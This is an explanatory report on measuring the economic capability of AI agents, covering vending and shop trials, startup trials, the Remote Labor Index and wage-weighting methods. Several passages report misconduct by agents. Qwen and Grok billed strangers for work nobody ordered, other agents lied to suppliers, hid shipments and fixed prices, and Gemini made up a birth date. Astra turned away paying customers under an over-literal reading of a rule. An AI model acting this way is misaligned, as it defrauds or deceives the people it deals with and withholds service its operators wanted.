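The skill involved may also be fairly narrow. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking needs a paid visit. Four of the five AI agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock and couldn't do other tasks, such as writing an email or doing AI research.

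### Real machines and real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with a real vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent was a copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet nicknamed Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit on goods bought from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, while Andon staff handled the goods. Andon charges its agents a fee for this kind of help, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*.

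Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The Decoder reports that employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost.

For the second phase, the companies switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and put an AI "chief executive" over it to set sales targets. They added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic kept changing the setup, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better models. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* passes on another explanation, that customers "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals."

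An agent's earnings depend on its customers. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

In June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that, after a year, he doubted humans could do much better with the office machine. That may be true of this machine, which had a good location, hundreds of potential customers in the building and people to restock it.

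Andon's agents have had more trouble running whole shops. In April 2026 the company signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 to run it. Human baristas served the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in roughly its first month. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that none of the dishes used. Andon attributes these purchases to past orders dropping out of Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Three days after Landymore's article, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more positive about the same café, and a few weeks of accounts can support either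 view.

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, started with $100,000, the same stake as in Suleyman's test, according to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*. Luna signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. In September a reporter from SFGate found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast.

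### Starting a business from nothing

Other trials gave agents money and accounts but no premises, and left them to find customers online.

| Trial (all 2026) | Starting money | Length | What people provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Bottleneck Labs | $350 | 24 hours | A working iPhone app with 61 users, and accounts | No new revenue; $250.50 left |
| Seven agents, Bottleneck Labs | $300 each | 72 hours | A computer and accounts | No revenue from customers; about $360 spent, plus $2,800 on computing |
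| Fifteen businesses, Andon Labs | $1,000 each | 77 hours | Accounts and a platform for running a company | $826 in sales; $2,742 lost before computing |

In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent made some good changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the second. Each agent was told to make as much money as it could. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors. Most agents chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Computing cost about $133 per agent per day, so each agent would have had to earn roughly that much to cover its computing cost.

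Andon Labs began the third trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on November 30. Three models each started five businesses. Faisal (2026) lists the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*: no unsolicited messages, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
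|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all fifteen companies. Astra came close to doing that. It concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it based this more on pessimism than on data. Astra also read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

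Fable was clearly the best at selling but ranked second by profit because it spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with perhaps 4% for a typical business run by humans. That comparison is better evidence of Fable's ability than its loss is, because when every agent loses money, a ranking by profit mostly favors the agents that do the least.

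### How many runs it takes

Business results vary a lot, even when the same agent runs the business. Suppose an agent's profit averages *m* per run with a standard deviation of *s*, the usual measure of spread. Over *n* runs, the average has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, which is roughly how far off it is likely to be by chance. For the average to stand two standard errors above zero,

*n* ≥ (2*s*/*m*)².

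If an agent earns $1,000 per run on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000, it takes 100 runs to reduce the standard error to $500, half the mean. With Suleyman's $100,000 stake, 100 runs would tie up $10 million for several months. The runs also wouldn't be independent, because 100 copies of one model would probably choose similar products and compete for the same buyers.

Andon's December trial had five runs per model. Astra's average loss was $113 smaller than Fable's, but the standard error of that difference is about $88, so the order of the top two could easily be luck. Half of Fable's total loss came from a single business, which printed funeral programs. Astra's lead over Gemini was $167, with a standard error of about $54, so it is less likely to be luck.

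Simulated tests are cheap to repeat. A hundred runs of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $10,400. Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of the agent's earnings, but only in a market where every customer is simulated.

One success would not prove that an agent has business skill, because it could have passed by gambling. An agent with no business skill could put its $100,000 on fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, until it had either $1 million or nothing. It would reach $1 million one time in ten, since its average result must equal the $100,000 it started with. If a developer ran ten such agents, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. Suleyman's original version of the test rules out this strategy by requiring sales on a retail platform. Requiring only that the agent make the money legally would still allow it, because many forms of gambling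 are legal.

### Capital, customers and signatures

An agent that starts with more money can earn more without being more capable. At 4% interest, $100,000 left in a bank earns $4,000 in a year and $300 earns $12. Dividing profit by starting capital only partly corrects for this, because some businesses need a minimum investment and others can use only a small one.

Market size puts an upper limit on earnings, since one vending machine can sell only so many drinks. As agents approach the most that the machine could earn, their balances will bunch together and the test will saturate like any other benchmark. In real markets, the limit changes with the season. One of Fable's two best-selling businesses in December was Santa Picked Up, which would presumably have sold much less in June.

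An AI also can't legally open a bank account in its own name, so a person has to do it, as Suleyman acknowledged. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI-run company with $100, 60 days and a revenue target of $10,000. A human had to set up the company's accounts before it could start, and after two days it had sold nothing.

Smaller formalities also get in the way. In Andon's December trial, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable would not enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini twice made one up and continued. If the law changed to let agents hold accounts and accept contracts, their earnings could rise suddenly without any change in the models. Tests that add up the price of completed freelance work avoid most of these problems, because the evaluator supplies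 the jobs and the agent doesn't need capital or customers.

### Money made by lying

In Bottleneck's trial of seven agents, Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code. When email providers blocked its messages, it began sending invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe would deliver them. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices. The researchers stopped both agents and voided the bills. If one stranger had paid Qwen's largest invoice, for $599, Qwen would have earned the most of the seven agents and made a profit before computing costs.

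Agents in Vending-Bench also lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda, when it was paying $1.35 and had asked for $1.00 without success. The rival matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

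When several agents run vending machines at the same location, some fix prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always decided against it.

An agent that joins a cartel or uses a fake quote raises its balance by taking money from someone else, so the balance no longer measures useful work. These tactics also make models hard to compare. Of two equally able agents, the one trained to be honest would often earn less, and so would appear less capable under an earnings threshold. High earnings don't require dishonesty, though, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than GPT-6 Sol, which did.

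The misconduct is itself informative. According to Latent Space, Anthropic's safety report on its Mythos Preview model had a section on Andon's findings of aggressive behavior. But evaluators find such behavior by reading the emails and the model's reasoning, and can't detect it from the final balance. Lying to a simulated supplier is also weaker evidence than billing a real person, because the model may suspect that the supplier is fictional.

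Whether to count dishonest income depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should exclude it if they want to know how much useful work an agent can do, but they have to include it if they want to know whether the agent could keep itself running, because it could pay for computing with stolen money.

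## How is the wage value of work done by AI measured?

To measure wage value, an evaluator gives an AI system a task that a client would pay a person to do, then judges whether the client would accept the result. If so, the evaluator counts the person's fee toward the wage value of the AI's work.

### From the employment test to the economic Turing test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test." AI programs would pass by doing the jobs people do for a living, and he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The fraction wasn't weighted by pay, so a cashier's job counted as much as a surgeon's.

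Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on a podcast in 2025. An employer takes on an agent for one to three months in a particular role. The agent passes for that role if the employer then wants to hire it and it turns out to be a machine. Mann would repeat the test across a basket of jobs, similar to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. He would say that transformative AI had arrived once agents passed for 50% of the basket, weighted by pay.

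The published benchmarks use single tasks, which take a person hours or days, rather than months of work in a job. A trial of several months can show whether an agent learns a firm's habits or forgets what a customer said weeks earlier, but the model's successor would often be released before the trial ended. Mann's 50% mark is a guess about when AI will have transformed the economy and has no particular connection to danger.

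### Counting projects and counting money

Let *p*ᵢ be what a person would charge for task *i*, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if a client would accept the AI's work and 0 if not. The wage value of the AI's work, as a share of all the work in the test, is

*V* = Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ.

If every task has the same price, *V* equals the automation rate, which is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. If prices differ, the two can differ widely. Suppose a test has nine projects at $100 and one at $2,100, for a total of $3,000.

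| What the agent completes | Share of projects | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the $100 projects | 50% | 16.7% |
| All nine $100 projects | 90% | 30% |
| Only the $2,100 project | 10% | 70% |

An agent that could do only the expensive project would pass a 50% threshold measured in money while failing nine times out of ten. That is the right result for estimating how much of the wage bill AI could take over. A safety evaluator is more interested in the model's capability, so price should matter to them only if expensive work is also harder for AI.

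Weighting by money makes the result less precise too. By a standard approximation, tasks with unequal weights give about as much information as

*n* = (Σ *p*ᵢ)² / Σ *p*ᵢ²

tasks with equal weights. For the ten projects above, *n* is 2.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on work that freelancers had already sold. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 550 projects from 358 people recruited on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After removing some of these projects and adding others from different sources, they had 240. Each includes the brief, the files needed to do the job, the finished work, the hours it took and its price.

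The 240 projects took over 6,000 hours of work and had a total price of $143,991. The mean time per project was 29 hours and the median was 11.5. The median price was $200. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a voice-over.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether it succeeded. The researchers also dropped content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have learned little from including them. That makes sense for a benchmark that has to last, but it means the score understates how much of Upwork's business AI can do.

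Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files, with the majority deciding the result. In the first round, they spent about 11 minutes on each judgment, so grading one agent on every project took up to 137 hours of their time.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliable grading because nearly all the work was bad, and two people who each passed one project in 40 at random would agree 95% of the time. The team's own audits are more reassuring. The team rechecked every success, and found no wrongly rejected good work when it regraded 50 random comparisons. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

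That agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5%. Its "dollars earned," the sum of the freelancers' prices for those six, came to $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. The top score has risen quickly since.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

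Some accounts of the July result, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give 16.1% instead of 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could grade only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to Fable 5. Fable succeeded on 35 of those, or 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 ungraded projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now shows 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably graded the other 22 later and accepted three. The difference hardly matters because the margin of error for a sample this size is about 4.6 points either way.

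*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. In a little over a year, the best agent went from six acceptable projects to about 99.

Some of the rise comes from better equipment. In 2025 the agents that worked through a simulated desktop had one hour per project by default, and no agent could spend more than $30 on computing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when needed and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other two models up to $50.

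More time and software can't explain the whole increase in scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had some of these improvements when it scored under 4%. To separate the model's contribution from that of the added time and software, someone would have to run an old model in the new setup. A regulator using the index as a threshold would have the same problem.

The computing budget also shows why wage value differs from savings. Mazeika and colleagues track savings with a measure they call "autoflation," the fall in the cost of the whole bundle when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

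autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*h*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) / Σ *h*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is the freelancer's price and *c*ᵢ the cost of the cheapest AI run that succeeds, or infinity if none does. In the ten-project example, an agent that did five of the $100 projects for $4 each would cut the bill from $3,000 to $2,520, a saving of 16%. If each run cost $150, the saving would be zero, though the agent would be just as capable. Savings matter to an ordinary client, but a criminal or a government might happily pay more than the going rate for work that nobody else will do. A safety threshold should therefore use the accepted work, whatever it cost to produce.

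Unlike revenue, wage value can be measured by testing a model before release, and it doesn't depend on what the developer charges.

### Why people still have to do the grading

Grading with an AI model would be cheaper and much faster. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both sets of files and inspects them as a client would. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the results matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then tested the judge on two new models.

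| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which would be good enough for a leaderboard, but a threshold depends on the absolute score. If a regulator had set the threshold at 15%, the judge would have put both models above it, although people had scored both well below it.

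The AI judge fails because inspecting the work takes the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and had no textures, which anyone who opened the file would have noticed. An AI judge that has trouble operating design software is likely to look only at the picture.

Human grading will get harder as well. In 2025 many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators need longer to find faults in nearly professional work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect them to disagree more often.

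### Other baskets of work, and very different scores

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares the Remote Labor Index with two other tests: OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, and APEX-Agents, built by the hiring company Mercor.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 finished freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 1,320 tasks that experts devised, from 44 occupations | 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers devised |
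| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval's tasks and on about 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, where it ran at a lower effort setting. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable digital work, and in both, experts compare the result with a person's. The gap comes mostly from the choice of tasks. GDPval's are largely research and writing tasks that end in a document or a spreadsheet, while the Remote Labor Index has many animation, 3D design and music projects, which language models handle less well.

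The "share of human work that AI can do" means little unless the basket of tasks is specified. Depending on the benchmark, a 50% threshold written into law in early 2026 could have already been crossed long before or still been far off.

The tests also differ in where their prices come from. A freelance project has an invoiced price, but nobody bought the tasks that experts devised for GDPval, so their value has to be estimated by multiplying the hours a professional would need by the wage in that occupation. This is reasonable for routine office work, but it assumes that an hour of a lawyer's time is worth the same whether it is spent on a merger or on formatting a table.

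A fourth benchmark, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer from 2025, values work at real freelance fees. It contains 1,488 software jobs, worth $1 million in total, that the expense-report company Expensify had posted on Upwork. Fees range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In about half the jobs, the AI writes code and automated tests check it. In the rest, it reads several freelancers' proposals and must pick the one the company's manager picked. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed jobs worth about $400,000. It solved 26% of the coding jobs in the public half of the benchmark. By November 2025, OpenAI reported that one of its own models solved about 80% of coding jobs.

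But the dollar total overstates the value of the models' work. An agent that picks the right proposal gets credit for the whole fee, even though the fee was for writing the code, which took far more effort than the manager spent choosing a proposal. Jobs of this kind account for more than half of the million dollars. A wage total is an accurate measure only if the AI did the work that each wage paid for.

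### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that these tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are too self-contained. The AI can't ask what the client meant, and no one sends back a first draft with comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply exactly the files each task requires. Mercor tried to make APEX-Agents more realistic by adding duplicate documents and material from unrelated projects, but the tasks still have no connection to a company's wider plans or rules. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean full automation. They would expect professionals to have AI carry out tasks and to spend more of their own time planning and checking, as programmers have begun to do.

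The criticism applies less to freelance work, which comes in self-contained projects. A freelancer who makes an animated advertisement usually knows little about the client's business and doesn't need to. The criticism matters much more for salaried jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which had just produced acceptable work on two in five freelance projects.

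For a safety threshold, an error in the other direction could be more serious. A person who wants to misuse a model can break a large job into self-contained tasks, give them to the model one at a time and handle the messy parts personally. A test of self-contained tasks may measure that kind of help quite well while giving little evidence of what the model could do unsupervised.

Safeguards can also lower the score without changing the underlying model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the government's restrictions, it added a filter that passes suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also caught some harmless programming requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on its software benchmark, APEX-SWE, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, while results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Anthropic's *Claude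 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, and that approved organizations can apply for access to Mythos because it lacks some of Fable's safeguards. An evaluator who tested only Fable could underestimate what the model can do in Mythos or for someone who stole it.

### Do expensive or long tasks defeat AI more often?

Money weighting would make more sense as a measure of capability if well-paid work were harder for AI. The first Remote Labor Index results seem to suggest that it is. Mazeika and colleagues list what each agent earned, and dividing that by the number of projects it completed successfully gives the average price of those projects.

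| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

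Every agent's share of the value was less than half its share of the projects. The projects each agent completed had an average price close to the median of $200, so they were fairly typical. The agents missed the few very expensive projects, which account for much of the total value. At least one cost more than $10,000, about 7% of the total. An agent that completes six projects out of 240 will usually miss a project like that by chance, even if price makes no difference to its success, so these results are too few to show whether agents do worse on expensive projects.

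The July results are better evidence, though they concern time rather than price. For each model, the Center for AI Safety compared success rates on projects that had taken the freelancer a short time and projects that had taken longer. Success did not fall on the longer projects, and if anything it rose slightly. Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' hours correlate well with their fees, so it would be surprising if price mattered much.

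SWE-Lancer's results by price show the opposite pattern from the agents' 2025 earnings. On the public half of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 36% of the jobs but earned 41.5% of the money. The jobs it completed were worth about $1,150 on average, compared with $1,000 for all the jobs. This is surprising because harder jobs should pay more in that market, where the fee for an unsolved job could rise until somebody solved it. The jobs that consist of picking a proposal may explain some of the difference, since the best proposal isn't necessarily harder to spot when the fee is higher.

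MIT researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after collecting workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of tasks drawn from occupational lists. AI's success rate fell only gradually as tasks got longer. The researchers compared AI progress to a rising tide, with success improving on short and long tasks together, rather than a crashing wave that affects one kind of work at a time.

In other tests, task length does matter. Clark describes OSWorld 2.0, in which agents carry out computer-based office tasks that would take a person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them, and performance dropped sharply as the tasks got longer. Coding tests show the same pattern, and some evaluators summarize a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a person.

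The disagreement probably comes from the kind of work the hours are spent on. A freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Much of that is fiddly manual work, which software can do quickly once it can do it at all. In OSWorld 2.0, a longer task has more items to track, more conflicting information to sort out, and more steps that can go wrong. If every step succeeds independently with probability *q*, a task with *k* steps succeeds with probability *q*ᵏ. At *q* = 0.98, that is 82% for ten steps and 13% for a hundred. The risk of failure doesn't compound this way in manual work, because the agent can repeat a bad step until it looks right.

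Some short tasks are also beyond current models. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting a video game in real time, both quick work for a skilled person. A freelancer's fee depends on how much time and training the work takes a person, and AI has different strengths. Wages may still roughly rank tasks by their difficulty for AI within a narrow field such as programming, but they don't across fields. A dollar of wage value in music transcription can therefore represent a very different level of AI ability from a dollar in report writing.

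### Estimates from job descriptions and conversations

The benchmarks cover a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. To estimate the wage value for the whole economy, researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and combine it with official wage data. They rate whether AI could do each task, estimate what share of the job it takes up, and assign it that share of the pay. If a bookkeeper earns $50,000 and spends 40% of the time entering invoices, and the raters decide that AI can enter invoices, then $20,000 of the salary counts as "exposed."

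The Iceberg Index, which researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in 2025, compares the skills of 151 million US workers in 923 occupations with what more than 13,000 AI tools can do. It estimates that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of all wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The jobs where AI use is already easy to see, mainly in technology, account for only 2.2% of wages.

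Researchers calculate such a figure without checking any finished work. Exposure means that AI's abilities overlap with a task's description, and the Iceberg researchers warn that it doesn't predict job losses. The descriptions can be very general. Mazeika and colleagues considered using O*NET for the Remote Labor Index but decided against it because it includes entries such as "Read materials to determine needed actions." Any chatbot can do that in some sense, and the same entry could describe a clerk reading a form or an engineer reading a crash report.

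Splitting a salary by time can also misvalue individual tasks. Suppose a surgeon earns $400,000 and spends a quarter of the week on paperwork. An exposure estimate would value the paperwork at $100,000, but the hospital pays that salary because of the operations and could pay a clerk far less to do the paperwork.

In 2025, Anthropic estimated the wage value of tasks in 100,000 real conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long a professional would need for each task without AI, and Anthropic multiplied that time by the wage for the occupation. The average task would have taken about an hour and a half and cost $55 in labor. People did bring these tasks to the model, but a conversation doesn't show whether the user could use the answer or how long it took to correct, and Claude was estimating the value of its own help. Users also tend to stop asking for things that didn't work the last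 time, so Claude looks better on this sample than it would on a random set of tasks.

Neither method would work well as a safety threshold. Exposure ratings describe tasks more than they describe any particular model, so they may not distinguish a new model from its predecessor. Conversation data is specific to a model, but it doesn't exist until people use the model.

### Why the wages have to come from a base year

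Once AI can do a task cheaply, people can no longer charge as much for it. If evaluators valued a model's work at current prices, the model's usefulness could therefore lower its wage value.

Suppose that in the first year an agent can do five of the nine $100 projects from the earlier example, which gives a wage value of 16.7%. By the third year a better agent can do all nine, though the $2,100 project still needs a person, and competition from AI has pushed the price of the nine smaller projects down to $20 each.

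| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the agent can do | 5 | 9 |
| Share of value at current prices | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| Share of value at first-year prices | 16.7% | 30% |

At current prices the agent seems to have lost half its ability. The remedy is to keep using the prices from a base year, *p*ᵢ,₀, and let only the AI's successes change:

*V*ₜ = Σ *a*ᵢ,ₜ*p*ᵢ,₀ / Σ *p*ᵢ,₀.

Statisticians value this year's output at an earlier year's prices to see whether a country is producing more or prices have just risen. The work AI does can be valued the same way, using wages from an earlier base year. That year should ideally be 2022 or earlier, since ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

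Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the freelance platform Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but that the average contract paid 13% less. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% and shifted toward cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's education, ratings and job history became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one.

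Not every price is falling. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Averages like these mix changes in price with changes in the kind of work clients buy. If small jobs disappear, the average contract gets bigger even if clients pay no more for the same work. A base-year measure avoids this by following the same tasks throughout.

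The Remote Labor Index already comes close to using base-year prices, because it keeps the price each freelancer originally charged. But the projects are from different years, mostly the past five, and the index does not adjust for inflation. As a result, older projects count for slightly less than they should, and "dollars earned" understates what the work would cost now. General inflation after the projects were finished does not change the share of value, because it would raise the numerator and denominator equally.

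A fixed basket also goes out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for forecasts or analyses of a period that has since passed, so a model may be able to look up the answer. New kinds of work also appear that aren't in the basket. Evaluators can replace the tasks from time to time and test the same models on the old and new sets to see how the scores correspond. They shouldn't simply take the new tasks' weights from today's market, or the work that AI learned first will nearly vanish from the total. But base-year prices preserve whatever was odd about pay in that year, including any power clients had to hold fees down.

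Some tasks may soon have no current price to use. A client who can get a poster or a translation from a chatbot won't post the job at all, rather than bargain with a freelancer for a lower fee. Huxiu reported that Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was clearly cutting into contracts of $500 or less. More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost less than $500.

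## How closely do wages follow skill?

Wage value weights each task by what a person would charge for it. These weights reflect ability only if better-paid people are generally more able. Labor economists have studied this relationship for more than fifty years and found that pay tracks ability, but only loosely.

### Pay in a competitive market

In the simplest theory of pay, workers earn their marginal product, the money value of the extra output one more worker adds. A firm keeps hiring while the next person would add more than the going wage, and stops when the two are equal. The OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills* draws the usual conclusion that skilled people earn more because they produce more.

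Consider a hypothetical garage that replaces windshields. The first installer adds $400 a day in revenue after the cost of the glass, the second $300, the third $220 and the fourth $150, because the garage starts to run out of space and customers. If the going wage is $220 a day, the garage hires three installers and pays each of them $220. If more people then learn the trade and the wage falls to $150, the three installers each earn almost a third less, though they are just as skilled. So even in the ideal case, a wage depends partly on how many other people can do the work.

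The theory assumes that several employers compete for the same people and that workers can move to whichever pays best. Where workers can't move, employers may pay them less than their marginal product (economists call this monopsony), and some firms pay more than others for the same work.

For wages to follow skill, employers must also know what each person adds, and at first they usually don't. According to the OECD, formal education matters most early in a career, and tested skills matter more later. This may be because employers hire on diplomas and learn afterwards what people can do. An OECD working paper, *How returns to skills depend on formal qualifications*, finds that skills do less to help people with little schooling into better occupations than they do for people with an intermediate level. That fits with employers judging applicants by their certificates. Two people who would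 do a job equally well can therefore earn different wages for years.

### What schooling and experience explain

The standard equation for pay comes from Mincer (1974), in *The Human Capital Earnings Function*. "Human capital" is the economists' term for what a person knows and can do, seen as an investment that pays off later. In its usual form the equation is

ln *y*ᵢ = *α* + *βS*ᵢ + *γX*ᵢ + *δX*ᵢ² + *ε*ᵢ.

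Here *y* is what person *i* earns in a year or an hour, *S* is years of schooling and *X* is years of work experience. The constant *α* sets the pay of someone with neither. *β* is roughly the proportional gain from another year of school, and *γ* the gain from a first year of experience. *δ* is normally negative, because experience adds less as a career goes on. *ε* covers everything else that affects pay, including talent and luck.

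Mincer fitted the equation to the 1959 earnings of nearly 29,000 white American men who worked outside farming. Each additional year of school was associated with about 11% more pay, and earnings peaked after about 34 years of work. Deming (2022) reviews later research in *Four Facts about Human Capital* and puts the gain at around 10% per year of school in many countries.

An evaluator who wants to use wages to measure skill needs to know how much of the variation in pay such equations explain. Deming's own estimates use the average hourly wages, between the ages of 25 and 54, of a group of Americans whom researchers have followed since 1979.

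| Data | What the equation includes | Share of variation in (log) pay explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mincer, annual earnings | Schooling | 7% |
| | Schooling and experience | 28.5% |
| | Schooling, experience and weeks worked | 52.5% |
| Deming, hourly wages | Schooling, race and gender | 30% |
| | The same, plus a test score from adolescence | 35% |

The jump to 52.5% has little to do with skill, since a man who worked more weeks was paid for more time. Race and gender aren't skills either, so Deming's figures slightly overstate the link between skill and wages. When Mincer's equation included only schooling and experience, a man one standard deviation above its prediction earned about twice the predicted amount, and a man one standard deviation below it earned about half.

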